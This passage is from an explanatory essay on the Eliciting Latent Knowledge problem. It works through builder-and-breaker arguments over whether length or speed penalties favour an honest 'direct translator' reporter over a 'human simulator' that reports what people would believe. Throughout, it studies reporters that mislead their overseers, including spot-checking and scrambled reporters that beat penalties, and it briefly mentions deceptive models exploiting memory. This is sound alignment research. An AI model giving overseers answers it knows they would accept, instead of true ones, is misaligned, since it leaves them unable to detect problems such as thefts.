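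In a footnote to the pseudocode, Christiano and colleagues say that the norm is probably not the most realistic choice and would need care, for example over the network's architecture. They leave the details of the complexity penalty open because they think essentially every version, including weight decay and early stopping, has the same counterexample. That may well be right, but showing that the simulator has the shorter description does not show that it has the smaller norm. A breaker who is attacking a norm penalty needs to compare norms. (Whether gradient descent prefers models that are simple in either sense is an empirical question.)

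Clock time has a different weakness. It can distinguish two reporters only if their parameters affect how long they run. In an ordinary network, every input passes through the same layers, so two reporters with the same architecture take about the same time whatever they compute. Christiano and colleagues note this condition and say that in practice one would calculate the time from the architecture and the input, so that gradient descent can act on it.

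Even an exact count of steps depends on the machine. Semenov and colleagues observe that there is no "right" model of computation for this purpose. Checking that a string of N symbols consists of zeros followed by an equal number of ones takes about N log N steps on a simple machine with one tape, but only about N steps with a second tape.

The builder also has to decide whether to count all of a model's operations (its circuit size) or only the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another (its circuit depth). Suppose the direct translator checks a million points for the diamond and combines the results in pairs. It performs about two million operations, but a computer with enough processors can do them in 21 rounds, one for the checks and 20 for the combining. If the human simulator performs 1,000 operations that each depend on the one before, it needs 1,000 rounds. Measuring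 depth therefore favours the translator, even though it performs about 2,000 times as many operations as the simulator.

### Averages and hard questions

A reporter has one description but a separate running time for each question, so the builder must choose how to combine the times. Christiano and colleagues apply one of their computation penalties to each question separately, so training favours the reporter with the lowest average time. Another option is to penalise the longest time on any question. According to the summary of his argument in *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, Paul Colognese prefers the average because a limit on the maximum leaves spare time on easier inputs that a misbehaving program could use.

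Penalizing the average number of steps also has a drawback, because the result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the translator always takes 5,000 steps, while the simulator takes 1,000 on an easy question and a million on a hard one. If one question in 100 is hard, the simulator averages 10,990 steps, so the penalty favors the translator. If one in 1,000 is hard, the simulator averages 1,999 steps, so the penalty favors the simulator. Penalizing the maximum instead favors the translator in both cases.

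The result also depends on whether the builder averages the times before or after taking logarithms. With one hard question in 100, the logarithm of the average time is 13.4 for the simulator and 12.3 for the translator. If the builder averages the logarithms instead, the simulator's figure falls to 10.1 and it scores better than the translator. Calling the penalty "like Kt" doesn't specify which order to use, because Levin defined Kt for a single output.

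### One kind of question or all of them

Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or for a single question. This can help the translator, which then has to locate only a few human concepts, while the simulator still needs its model of a human.

Suppose the 60,000-bit translator covers 20 concepts at 3,000 bits each. The 6,329-bit simulator in the table is shorter than that full translator, but longer than a translator that answers only questions about the diamond's location, which takes 3,000 bits. Counting the bits of each reporter separately gives the translator this advantage, because the simulator can no longer spread the length of one human model over 20 kinds of question. The breaker should also be allowed to trim the simulator by removing any part of the human model that has no bearing on diamonds. In a world with a larger predictor,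 translating even one concept could take more than 6,329 bits.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that even an honest reporter for a single question could help developers somewhat, for example by letting them train a general reporter to agree with the narrow ones they already trust.

### Reusing the predictor's parts

The remaining choice is whether to count the predictor's machinery toward the complexity of a reporter that uses it. K(reporter) counts everything the reporter contains, while Kolmogorov's relative complexity, K(reporter | predictor), counts only what someone who already has the predictor would need to add.

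Free reuse makes the human simulator cheaper still. A predictor that forecasts events involving people needs a good model of human behaviour, so the reporter can point to that model instead of containing its own. If 6,000 of the simulator's 6,329 bits describe how people reason and a pointer takes 200 bits, the simulator shrinks to 529 bits. Christiano and colleagues think such sharing is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. Their pseudocode charges only for the reporter's own parameters, so joint training could also move machinery out of the reporter and into the predictor, where it adds nothing to the penalty. (The translator benefits from reuse mainly in running time, because it can read off the results of inference that the predictor has already done.)

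Christiano had this kind of reuse in mind when he first wrote about the problem, but ARC's report sets it aside for two reasons. First, a builder might find a way to stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, but the reporter could then learn its own and still be simpler than the direct translator. Second, a simulator with its own human model is a more general counterexample, because it works whether or not the predictor models people.

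Christiano and colleagues also doubt that a builder can benefit from the predictor's knowledge of people. They expect such attempts to lead back to the case in which the predictor contains no humans. A builder who blocks reuse has therefore dealt with the 529-bit simulator but still has to beat the 6,329-bit one.

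## Comparing description lengths

Suppose the builder sets R to the number of bits needed to describe a reporter. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so training selects the shorter one. The builder argues that the translator is shorter, and the breaker looks for a world in which it isn't.

### Why the translator might be shorter

A person who watches the SmartVault's footage relies on many beliefs to decide that the diamond is safe, such as that diamonds stay put unless someone moves them, that thieves have to get in somehow, and that cameras usually show what is in front of them. The human simulator has to contain all of these beliefs, whereas the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's net, because the predictor already models how things affect one another. Christiano and colleagues give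 this as the intuition behind penalizing complexity.

The translator has a further advantage if each reporter answers only one kind of question. The simulator's description can't be shortened as much, because a person's answer about the diamond also depends on their beliefs about thieves, screens and cameras.

Christiano's post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* writes the honest answer as

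IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here s′, P′ and O′ are the AI's counterparts of the human's s, P and O, and c is a map from the AI's picture of events to the human's. The AI already has P′ and O′, and both reporters use Answer, so the translator's own length is roughly that of c. The simulator needs P and O instead of c. A length penalty therefore favours the translator if c takes fewer bits than P and O together.

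### How the translator can outgrow the simulator

The breaker replies that P and O describe a person, so they stay the same length however large the predictor becomes. The map c connects the person's concepts to the predictor's, so it can grow as the predictor becomes larger or more alien. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on its length. They conclude that the translator eventually becomes longer than the simulator, even if the reporter answers only one narrow kind of question.

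Their example is a reporter that answers questions about how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator has to identify which bodies are people. If it represents molecules instead, the translator also has to identify which molecules make up a body. Atoms and fields each add another layer. If each layer takes 2,000 bits and the simulator takes 7,000, a translator with three layers (6,000 bits) is shorter than the simulator, but one with four (8,000 bits) is longer.

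Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic, and that no one could extend it forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. This does little to weaken the breaker's case, because the breaker needs only one world in which the translator is at least as long as the simulator, and the translator doesn't have to grow without limit for that to happen. To use the concession, a builder would have to show that the translator stops getting longer before it reaches the simulator's length.

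Eliciting Latent Knowledge describes a predictor that reasons in terms of some deeper physics as unlikely, and suggests that if one did arise, a suitable penalty would probably pick out the translator fairly easily. A greater worry in the report is predictors whose workings people would not recognise as concepts at all. Another possibility is a predictor that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The report also calls it plausible that translating the deep learning models of 2021 would already be complex, but gives no measurement of this.

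A messy predictor might reach the crossing point later than a tidy one. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works on Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters. It might also work on a realistic model with up to a trillion parameters, because most of its parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. They still expect the method to fail eventually.

### A toy world made of cells

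Christiano and colleagues use John Conway's Game of Life to make the argument more precise. The game consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

The people in this example can see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing totals with a short list of objects.

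| Object | Live cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random |
| Stable | varies | stays still |
| A | 4 | stays still |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally |
| E | 13 | moves along a row or column, twice as fast as D |

They also have rules about how the objects arise. For example, two colliding objects become Active, and an Active region sends out a D on 2 percent of steps. "Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for anything they can't identify more exactly. If they know that a D is at (4, 10) at time 30, they can work out that it will be at (5, 11) at time 34.

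The predictor has learned the real rules. It considers many possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that don't match the observed totals, and forecasts from the rest. Suppose someone asks for the probability that a D will be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D and adds the probabilities of the histories that have this pattern at that place and time. The human simulator takes only the totals from each history, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and reports the person's probability.

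*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier post, describes a case in which the two reporters disagree. The people in it distinguish still life, which never changes, from soup, which changes unpredictably. The post imagines a self-regulating soup whose number of live cells stays constant. The predictor represents the changing cells, so the translator answers that the region is soup. The simulator has only the constant total as evidence, so it answers that the region is still life.

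The post adds a story in which the mistake matters. People have surrounded an important moving object with a thick wall of still life to keep soup from knocking it off course. An adversary turns part of the wall into self-regulating soup and gets through, while the people still believe the wall is intact.

### Counting the bits

The only part of the translator that can get long is the list of cell patterns that correspond to the human objects. The only long part of the simulator is the rules for how those objects behave. Christiano and colleagues consider objects made of more cells. The list grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to record every cell. The rules grow more slowly, because a large object that moves diagonally needs much the same rule as a small one.

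They don't attach numbers to this, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose people recognise six patterns of n cells each, and the translator spends one bit on each cell to record whether it is alive. The simulator needs 5,000 bits for its rules and its reasoning procedure, whatever the size of the objects. Its rules also contain 100 numbers, such as sizes and distances, that grow with n. A number of about n takes log₂ n bits to write down, so

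translator = 6n

simulator = 5,000 + 100 log₂ n

| Cells per pattern (n) | Translator, in bits | Simulator, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 5,664 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 5,997 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 6,329 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 6,993 |

The translator is much shorter than the simulator when the patterns are small. The two are equally long near n = 1,000, and at n = 10,000 the translator is more than nine times as long. A reporter that answers questions about only one of the six patterns needs n bits instead of 6n. Even if the breaker can't shorten the simulator, this reporter becomes as long as the simulator at about n = 6,260, so specialising only raises the pattern size at which the breaker wins.

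The formula 6n applies only when the translator has to list every cell, and some concepts have shorter definitions. For example, a region of any size is a still life if none of its cells changes from one step to the next. In the earlier post, each number that people see is the total for a square of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, so a still life that fills a square covers 10¹⁴ cells. The translator can recognise it without storing any of them. The breaker therefore needs concepts that take longer to define in the predictor's terms as the predictor grows, not just large objects. An irregular moving object with thousands of cells may be one such concept.

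### A translator that searches

Even an irregular pattern may have a short description. The translator could replace the stored cells of object D with an instruction to find the smallest pattern that moves diagonally at a certain speed. Descriptions of other objects might need a few more facts. If only length counts, the builder can propose this translator, and the breaker can't dismiss it by pointing to the 60,000-bit version.

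There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in 10,000 cells, so a reporter that tries them one by one would never finish. Levin's Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time to the length, but for this reporter that is about 10,000 bits, which is more than the simulator's length of 6,329 bits. A billion steps would add only about 30 bits to the simulator. The searching translator is therefore a reply to a pure length penalty, but to few other penalties.

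Christiano and colleagues have a related idea in which the search happens during training. A reporter might specify only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. Training would then look for a function of the predictor's variables that fits these facts. This reporter could take fewer bits to describe than the simulator, since a few facts are enough to pick out diamonds, whereas the simulator has to contain everything people believe about them.

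The search must also avoid the human simulator, which it could find because "whatever a person would take to be a diamond" fits the same facts. In the Game of Life, the builder can exclude the simulator by allowing only functions that check for a fixed pattern of cells. A realistic predictor may store the same fact in different places on different occasions, so the builder would need some other restriction. Christiano and colleagues hope a suitable one could be learned through training, but they say it isn't clear that one exists.

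### Christiano's 2021 proposal

Another way to help the translator is to give it credit for the information it contains about the predictor. Christiano proposed this in 2021, before ARC's report, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He considered a model that predicts people's answers by reusing its own representation of people. Answering honestly takes many more bits to specify, because it requires rules for translating between the model and ordinary language.

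Christiano supposes that the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion. Adding a head that answers honestly takes 10,000 bits, and adding one that predicts human answers takes 1,000. A plain length penalty therefore favors the imitating model, at N + 1,000 bits, over the honest model, at N + 10,000.

His proposal builds one model with both heads, in two stages. The first stage uses N/2 + 11,000 bits to specify the two heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, and considers only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

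The requirement of agreement saves bits because it leaves fewer versions to choose from. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, but if a rule has already excluded all but 64, picking one of those takes only 6. Most of the people that the second stage might fill in would not use language in the way the honest head does. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would, the requirement saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

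(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

The model with an honest head now takes as many bits to describe as the imitator. Christiano didn't expect to do better. Turning one head into a copy of the other always makes them agree, so agreement can save at most about as many bits as the honest head takes. The proposal removes the bias towards imitation without creating one towards honesty, and a tie counts in the breaker's favour.

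Christiano suggested breaking the tie with better labels. Suppose a careful labelling process corrects some mistakes made by a simple one, and that predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the simple one. The simple imitator no longer fits all the data. A model with an honest head and a simple imitating head still takes N + 1,000 bits to describe, because the developers check the heads' agreement only on questions that the simple process gets right. A model that imitates the careful process takes N + 2,000 bits, so the honest model's description is 1,000 bits shorter. He called the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic".

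### Attacks on the proposal

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that also came out of work with Christiano, first considers whether the honest head needs help at all. A model that represents people must contain a lot of information about language, which the honest head might reuse. The post calls this very plausible but describes two cases in which it would fail. If the model represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the information about language. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, including their mistakes, the honest head might copy the mistakes along with the language.

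The post then objects to the proposal itself, arguing that a bad model can also impose conditions on the second stage, of which the agreement requirement is one example, and that doing so adds only the bits needed to state them. For example, a bad model can leave the entire world model to the second stage and require that its deductions never contradict one another, which may save many bits.

The honest model can add the same condition, but the two conditions may overlap. If ruling out contradictions already determines 3,000 of the 10,000 bits of information about language, agreement between the heads saves only the remaining 7,000. The honest model's description is then 3,000 bits too long to tie.

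A revised version of the proposal checks for agreement on all possible inputs, not only on the training data, but it has its own problems. The second stage might fill in people who would never choose to live for a million years, so that the model doesn't have to get their answers right in that situation. The revised version also has to excuse disagreement on questions people can't understand, so the second stage can fill in people who understand nothing, which excuses every disagreement. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal.

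Christiano raised a different difficulty in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. There the simulator has its own model of how people see the world, and the description of this model can also be shortened, because it has to describe the same world as the AI's model. He suspected that it might be shortened a lot, because people may have arrived at their view of the world by looking for simple models that predict well, and a search that prefers short descriptions would find such a model easily. A map c chosen at random has no such advantage. He was not very confident in this argument and left open the possibility that c is simple enough.

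### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

ARC's report turns the idea into a penalty on the reporter. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which works only if those variables have the right meaning. Most changes to the predictor would make the translator's answers meaningless. The human simulator needs only the variables that hold the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these the same way.

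Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with to the penalty on its length. They explain in a footnote that the translator's bits do "double duty" by specifying how the reporter answers and narrowing down what the predictor must be like. If a reporter works with only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ predictors, specifying the right one takes only 1,000 more bits once the reporter is known. The reporter's length plus this logarithm is therefore the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and the predictor together.

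Nobody can count all the predictors that work with a reporter, so the pseudocode estimates how specific the reporter is by searching for a simpler predictor that works with it. In simplified form, the penalty is

penalty = L(actual predictor) − L(alternative predictor) + size of the reporter

L(predictor) = size of the predictor + implausibility of the reporter's answers when it uses that predictor

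L here is a loss for predictors, not the question-answering loss. The predictor imagines some footage, the reporter answers a question about it, and a person judges whether the answer is plausible given the footage. The search then changes the predictor to minimize L, which produces the alternative predictor. If a much simpler predictor works just as well with the reporter, the difference between the first two terms is large.

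Let P, T and S be the lengths of the predictor, the direct translator and the human simulator. In the ideal case, the actual predictor is the simplest one the translator works with, so the first two terms cancel and the translator's penalty is T. The simulator works with an almost empty predictor, so its penalty is P + S. With the Game of Life figures, T = 60,000 and S = 6,329.

| Predictor's length (P) | Translator's penalty | Simulator's penalty | Lower penalty |
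|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 1,006,329 | translator |
| 3,000 | 60,000 | 9,329 | simulator |

The translator wins if P is greater than T − S, which is 53,671 bits. Under the plain length penalty, it lost no matter how long the predictor was, so the new penalty helps the builder.

The margin in the first row is probably too generous. A 60,000-bit dictionary can hardly specify every detail of a million-bit predictor, so some simpler predictor would presumably work with it too. The footnote on double duty describes a more modest ideal, in which the translator and the predictor together take little more space than the predictor alone. The translator's penalty is then about 1,000,000, and it still beats the simulator, but by about 6,329 bits instead of 946,329. It wins only if at least 53,671 of its 60,000 bits, or about 89 percent, also help specify the predictor.

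The estimate can also go wrong if people judge answers one at a time, because the simplest predictor that works with a reporter may then be one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen. Christiano and colleagues would also check whether the answers imply reasonable conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay where it is. The reporter could also learn to make the search for an alternative predictor too hard. The search would then find nothing simpler, and the reporter would get a low penalty even though it would work with many predictors. To address this, Christiano and colleagues suggest measuring how much the reporter helps to compress each step of the predictor's training, instead of only the finished predictor.

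### Short laws and a vast net

The breaker answers with Christiano and colleagues' model of physics, in which many atoms obey a few laws. The model's net has a variable for every atom, so translation can be long, but describing the net requires stating the laws only once.

The Game of Life is an extreme case. A cell's next state depends only on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A table with 18 entries covers every combination, so 18 bits are enough to specify the rules, however large the grid is. The objects people care about can still be patterns of 10,000 cells, which is how P can be as low as 3,000 while T is 60,000.

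Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offers, as an alternative to physics, a predictor that applies a few simple rules of thought very widely. Its combined list of the features of this counterexample and earlier ones includes that the human's net is simpler than the predictor's, and that the predictor's net has a description that is simpler than the human's net. Both can be true only if the first statement is about the nets' size when written out in full and the second is about their shortest descriptions.

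A builder might try to beat the short predictor by weighting the difference between the first two terms of the penalty more heavily. Multiplying that difference by 20 raises the simulator's penalty at P = 3,000 to 20 × 3,000 + 6,329 = 66,329, so the translator wins with its lower penalty of 60,000.

The breaker replies with a simulator that works with only one predictor. It contains a description of that predictor and gives nonsensical answers when paired with a different one. Before each answer, it can pick a variable at random and test whether its value follows from its parents under the described laws, so it doesn't have to check the whole net. If the predictor uses other laws, some of these checks fail, and people notice the nonsense. Christiano and colleagues point out that a few such checks can make the simulator more sensitive to the predictor's details than the direct translator is.

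No simpler predictor works with the spot-checking simulator, so the first two terms cancel and their weight no longer matters. The simulator's own length is about P + S, or 9,329 bits, plus a little for the checking procedure. The extra weight therefore doesn't help the builder. It could even do harm, because if a reporter memorised details of the predictor, each bit would count against it once and in its favour 20 times. When Christiano and colleagues recommend the penalty for practical use, they say the two parts must have equal weight.

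Two contest entries tried to repair the penalty by also penalizing any reporter that someone could easily change into one that works with many predictors, for example by deleting the spot check. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the breaker can respond with a scrambled version of the reporter, in which removing the check is as hard as learning a new human simulator from scratch. Scrambling adds some length, but the scrambled reporter is still shorter than the translator if the translator is long enough.

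### Are the starting conditions short?

A predictor has to represent the world's starting state as well as its laws, and the starting state may take far more bits. A predictor that forecasts what happens in a room has to give a high probability to arrangements of atoms that form human beings. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the part representing the starting state is necessarily complex, because it includes everything the predictor has learned about human psychology. The breaker's short predictor might therefore be impossible in any world that contains people.

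The same problem arises for ordinary objects. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a toy predictor that starts from a random grid in which each cell has a 10 percent chance of being alive, which takes almost no space to describe. But another example in the post is an AI with a detailed model of physics, whose starting conditions include the concept of a strawberry. To describe the world reasonably well, the AI has to represent that supermarkets contain objects with a certain combination of colour, shape and flavour.

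Christiano and colleagues reply that information about people doesn't favour the translator. The simulator also contains a full account of how people answer questions, so it narrows down that part of the predictor just as well. The translator has to make up for its extra length by narrowing down the rest of the predictor.

For example, suppose the laws take 3,000 bits and the people take 6,000, so P is 9,000. The simulator gets credit for the people, so its penalty is 9,000 − 6,000 + 6,329 = 9,329. The translator gets credit for the people and the laws, but its penalty is still 60,000. The builder's proposal still fails with people in the predictor, because the simulator has the lower penalty.

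The outcome could change if the starting conditions also contain a lot of information about diamonds, cameras and buildings. Suppose this takes another 60,000 bits, so P is 69,000. On the more modest estimate, the translator can save at most its own length, so its penalty is at least 69,000. The simulator's penalty is 69,000 − 6,000 + 6,329 = 69,329. The translator can therefore win by at most 329 bits, and only if nearly all of its 60,000 bits are used twice.

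The breaker might still avoid long starting conditions by proposing a predictor that describes a much simpler early world and lets people evolve in it. Christiano and colleagues would treat that as a separate problem, in which the predictor contains a learning process of its own. They doubt the penalty can be made to work but say the question isn't completely settled.

The Game of Life example doesn't settle the comparison either, because its people observe the grid from outside. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* acknowledges that its toy world leaves out the fact that people and cameras are part of the world, and assumes that including them would make the problem harder. A builder can fairly ask the breaker for a test case in which the people are inside the grid, and then compare the description lengths again.

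## Comparing running times

A builder who can't rely on short descriptions can set R to the number of steps a reporter takes to answer a question. Training then selects the faster of two reporters that answer every training question correctly. The penalty counts only the reporter's own steps, so the reporter can use anything the predictor has already computed without being penalized for the steps that computation took.

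### Why the translator might be faster

Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator has to run inference over the whole human Bayes net to answer even one simple question, while the direct translator apparently only has to look up the answer.

The advantage is clearest if the reporter answers one question at a time. Suppose the simulator's inference takes a billion steps and the translator's lookup takes 100 million, so the translator is ten times faster on a single question. If someone asks 20 questions about the same footage and the simulator keeps the results of its inference, it averages 50 million steps per question and is faster than the translator. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarises Colognese's related point about deceptive models, that memory weakens a speed penalty because a model can store a result in one episode and use it in another. The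 builder can avoid this problem by clearing the reporter's memory after each question.

### How a larger predictor slows the translator

The translator's lookup also takes time, and can take longer as the predictor gets larger. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor whose net has 10¹³ nodes (variables). Almost any question might then require the reporter to look at a great many nodes, which would be slow even if each one took little work.

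Suppose the translator reads 1 percent of the nodes at one step each, and the simulator always takes a billion steps.

| Nodes in the predictor's net | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | translator wins |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | tie, so the simulator is admissible |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | simulator wins |

A builder might reply that the translator still does very little work compared with the predictor. Christiano thinks a reporter's running time can grow without limit as the predictor grows, but he is not convinced that it can grow without limit relative to the predictor's. A reporter that always adds 1 percent to the predictor's running time would be practical to use. However, training compares the translator with the simulator, which is a hundred times faster in the last row. Measuring both times as fractions of the predictor's doesn't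 change which is faster.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

So far this is the same counterexample that defeated the length penalty, with steps instead of bits. The builder has a better reply this time, because the simulator's running time may not stay at a billion steps.

The simulator's running time, unlike its length, depends on how much inference it does with the human's net. To match an operator's labels, it already has to check for all 100 software flaws, and harder questions would require more inference.

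The predictor also has to do difficult inference, but it does this in its own net to forecast the footage, so the work doesn't add to the reporter's running time. The translator can read off the results, while the simulator has to start again from the footage. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the time the translator saves may grow as the AI gets bigger, which would give it a lasting advantage.

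The last row of the table would then change. Moving from 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ nodes makes the translator a thousand times slower, so it takes 10¹¹ steps. If the simulator also needs a thousand times as much inference to keep matching the labels, it takes 10¹² steps, and the translator is still ten times faster.

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a reply to ARC's report, explains the argument in terms of accuracy. Perfect inference should be impossible in any finite case, so how well a reporter answers depends on how much computation goes into its inference. The translator can use the predictor's computation without having to repeat it. The length penalty doesn't help the builder in this way, because under that penalty reuse mainly benefits the simulator.

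### The counterexample: easy questions

The breaker responds by assuming that every training question needs only easy inference in the human's net, so that a billion steps are always enough to answer it correctly. The simulator then has a perfect score and a constant running time. The translator's running time still grows with the predictor, so the simulator is faster in a world with a large enough predictor. Outside training, the simulator still misses any theft that a person would miss.

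The breaker doesn't have to claim that inference in the human's net is always easy. Christiano and colleagues consider that claim implausible, because many problems in the world would take exponential work to solve. They give encrypted text as an extreme example. A person who sees only the scrambled message can list the messages it might stand for, but finding the right one could mean trying every key, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

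Encrypted messages don't help the builder separate the simulator from the translator. An operator could write a message, encrypt it in front of the camera and label the footage with the original text. The simulator couldn't recover that text, but the predictor can't break the code either. It forecasts the scrambled text without working out the original, so the translator has nothing to look up and both reporters get the question wrong.

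The builder could let the predictor see the key, but the simulator could then use it too and decrypt the message just as quickly. If the key appears in the footage, the simulator can read it there. If the predictor has learned a key that the building always uses, the breaker can add that key to the simulator's description, making the description 128 bits longer.

### Running times in the Game of Life

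Christiano and colleagues also compare running times in their Game of Life example, where the translator looks for patterns of cells and the simulator infers objects from the totals that people can see. They assume that most steps take little computation for either reporter, including finding the pattern that corresponds to an object and extracting the totals from a history of the grid. The translator's only slow step is checking whether a pattern is present at a given place, and the simulator's is checking whether a history of objects fits the totals.

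The translator compares n cells to check a pattern of n cells. The simulator's work grows more slowly, because Christiano and colleagues assume that people who live among larger objects also make coarser observations. For example, if the objects are ten times as wide, people might count live cells in blocks ten times as wide, which leaves no more totals to compare than before.

The example has no numbers, so suppose that for each history of the grid the translator takes n steps and the simulator takes 2,000 log₂ n.

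| Cells per pattern (n) | Translator, in steps | Simulator, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19,932 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 26,575 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 33,219 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 39,863 |

With these figures, the translator is faster than the simulator at 10,000 cells, although by the earlier figures it is more than nine times as long. A breaker may therefore need a larger world under a time penalty than under a length penalty.

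The builder can speed up the translator by letting it stop at the first cell that doesn't match. Suppose the pattern is present in one check out of 100, and the translator otherwise finds a mismatch after about ten cells. At n = 100,000 it then averages about 1,010 steps, far fewer than the simulator. But the average still grows in proportion to n. At ten million cells it is about 100,000 steps, against 46,507 for the simulator, so the breaker wins with larger patterns.

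The breaker can use the reuse argument if a builder also objects that extracting the totals must take a lot of computation, since it requires counting every cell in a block. The predictor has already counted the cells to discard histories that don't match the footage, so the simulator gets the totals with no extra computation.

The weakest part of the analysis is the assumption about how many histories of objects the simulator has to consider. In ARC's pseudocode, the simulator goes through every history that people think possible. The number of histories could be enormous, and it could grow if the training questions became harder. The analysis shows how the time for one comparison grows with the size of the objects, but it doesn't show that easy inference is enough to answer the training questions.

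### What hard questions would have to achieve

The builder chooses the training data, so it can next look for questions that force the simulator to do more inference. People must know the answers to label the questions. The predictor must also represent the answers, or the translator would fail too. Finally, the simulator must be unable to answer correctly with little computation.

An operator can satisfy the first requirement by setting up something complicated. Suppose a plan combines six of the 100 software flaws. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six flaws from 100, so if the simulator has to test each combination at 1,000 steps, it needs about 1.2 trillion steps. The translator in the 10¹³-node world needs only 100 billion, which makes it about 12 times faster. It can also answer correctly if the predictor had to identify the six flaws to forecast the footage.

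The breaker can still reply that if only one training question in 100 is this hard and the others take a billion steps, the simulator averages about 13 billion steps, fewer than the translator's 100 billion. The breaker can also choose a predictor with 10¹⁵ nodes, for which the translator needs ten trillion steps. A fixed set of hard questions therefore only means that the breaker needs a larger predictor. The builder wants a recipe whose questions get harder as the predictor gets larger, but not so hard that the predictor fails them.

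The simulator may also have a shortcut. If each flaw leaves its own trace in the footage, the simulator can test for the flaws one at a time, which takes 100 tests instead of 1.2 billion. Or it can look up in the predictor which of the 100 familiar flaws the plan exploits, and use that to run the human's inference. This reporter saves nearly all the time that a translator would save on the operator's questions, but it still misses the transistor attack, which is not in the human's net.

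Christiano and colleagues allow for such replies in their requirements for the dataset. It would have to make direct translation an efficient way to save time, and ensure that no other change to the simulator saves more. They also doubt that hard questions would give the translator an advantage in accuracy, because a question that is too hard for the simulator may well be too hard for the translator.

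Some entries in the 2022 prize contest tried to make inference harder in another way, by hiding random parts of the input. The simulator would then have to work out whether the missing part contained a clue that a person would have noticed. The Alignment Research Center replied that a modified simulator could give its best guess under this uncertainty. Hiding parts of the input also makes inference harder for any other predictor that has to work from the same input.

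In practice, Christiano and colleagues would include questions that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for someone who knows what happened. They have no good recipe for writing them and would rely on highly skilled labellers. (Checking a reporter's answers to different inputs against each other is another possible source of hard questions.)

### Why the question stayed open

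Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than the ones before it. They can't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and leave the search for one to further research.

The breaker has to assume more to defeat the time penalty than the length penalty. Both counterexamples need a predictor that is hard to translate, and the builder has no control over what the predictor learns. The counterexample to the time penalty also needs training questions that a fixed amount of inference can handle, and the builder writes those questions. It defeats any particular dataset that meets this condition, but it doesn't cover the whole family of strategies because it doesn't show that every possible dataset meets it.

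The builder may not need honesty to be the fastest policy. Christiano and colleagues would be happy to show that direct translation is useful enough for the best-scoring reporter to contain instructions for it, even if that reporter sometimes does something else. They think the hardest part of the problem is finding any question to which direct translation is the answer.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* is more sceptical. It calls the reuse argument very fragile because it depends on both the difficulty of inference and the complexity of the training data. Its main objection is that the lookup table beats a penalty on time alone, so the builder has to penalize length too in order to exclude the table, and the translator's extra length then counts against the translator again.

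In the earlier figures, the simulator's total was 106,329 bits at 0.0001 bits per step, so a translator with a longer description loses even if it answers instantly. A higher rate raises this limit, but the builder has to choose the rate before the breaker chooses the world. As long as the simulator's running time stays fixed, the breaker can win with a long enough translator. Hard questions could change this only by making the simulator's running time grow with the translator's length.

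*Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests using circuit size to avoid choosing a rate. The number of gates in a circuit measures its computation and is also a kind of description length. The post finds no clear reason why this balance would favour the translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't. Easy questions remain a problem, though, because a circuit that reads 100 billion nodes needs at least roughly that many gates, whereas one that carries out the simulator's billion steps may need only a modest multiple of a billion.

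A speed penalty can also favour bad reporters that don't simulate anyone. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a model that learns how spheres bounce in a box. If spheres in the training data collide only with their neighbours, the fastest model checks only for collisions between neighbours, and it fails once the spheres mix. A translator might similarly learn to look for the diamond only in places where it turned up during training. More varied data would help, as the post says of the spheres, but the builder then has to make the data both varied and hard.

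### Charging for the predictor's work

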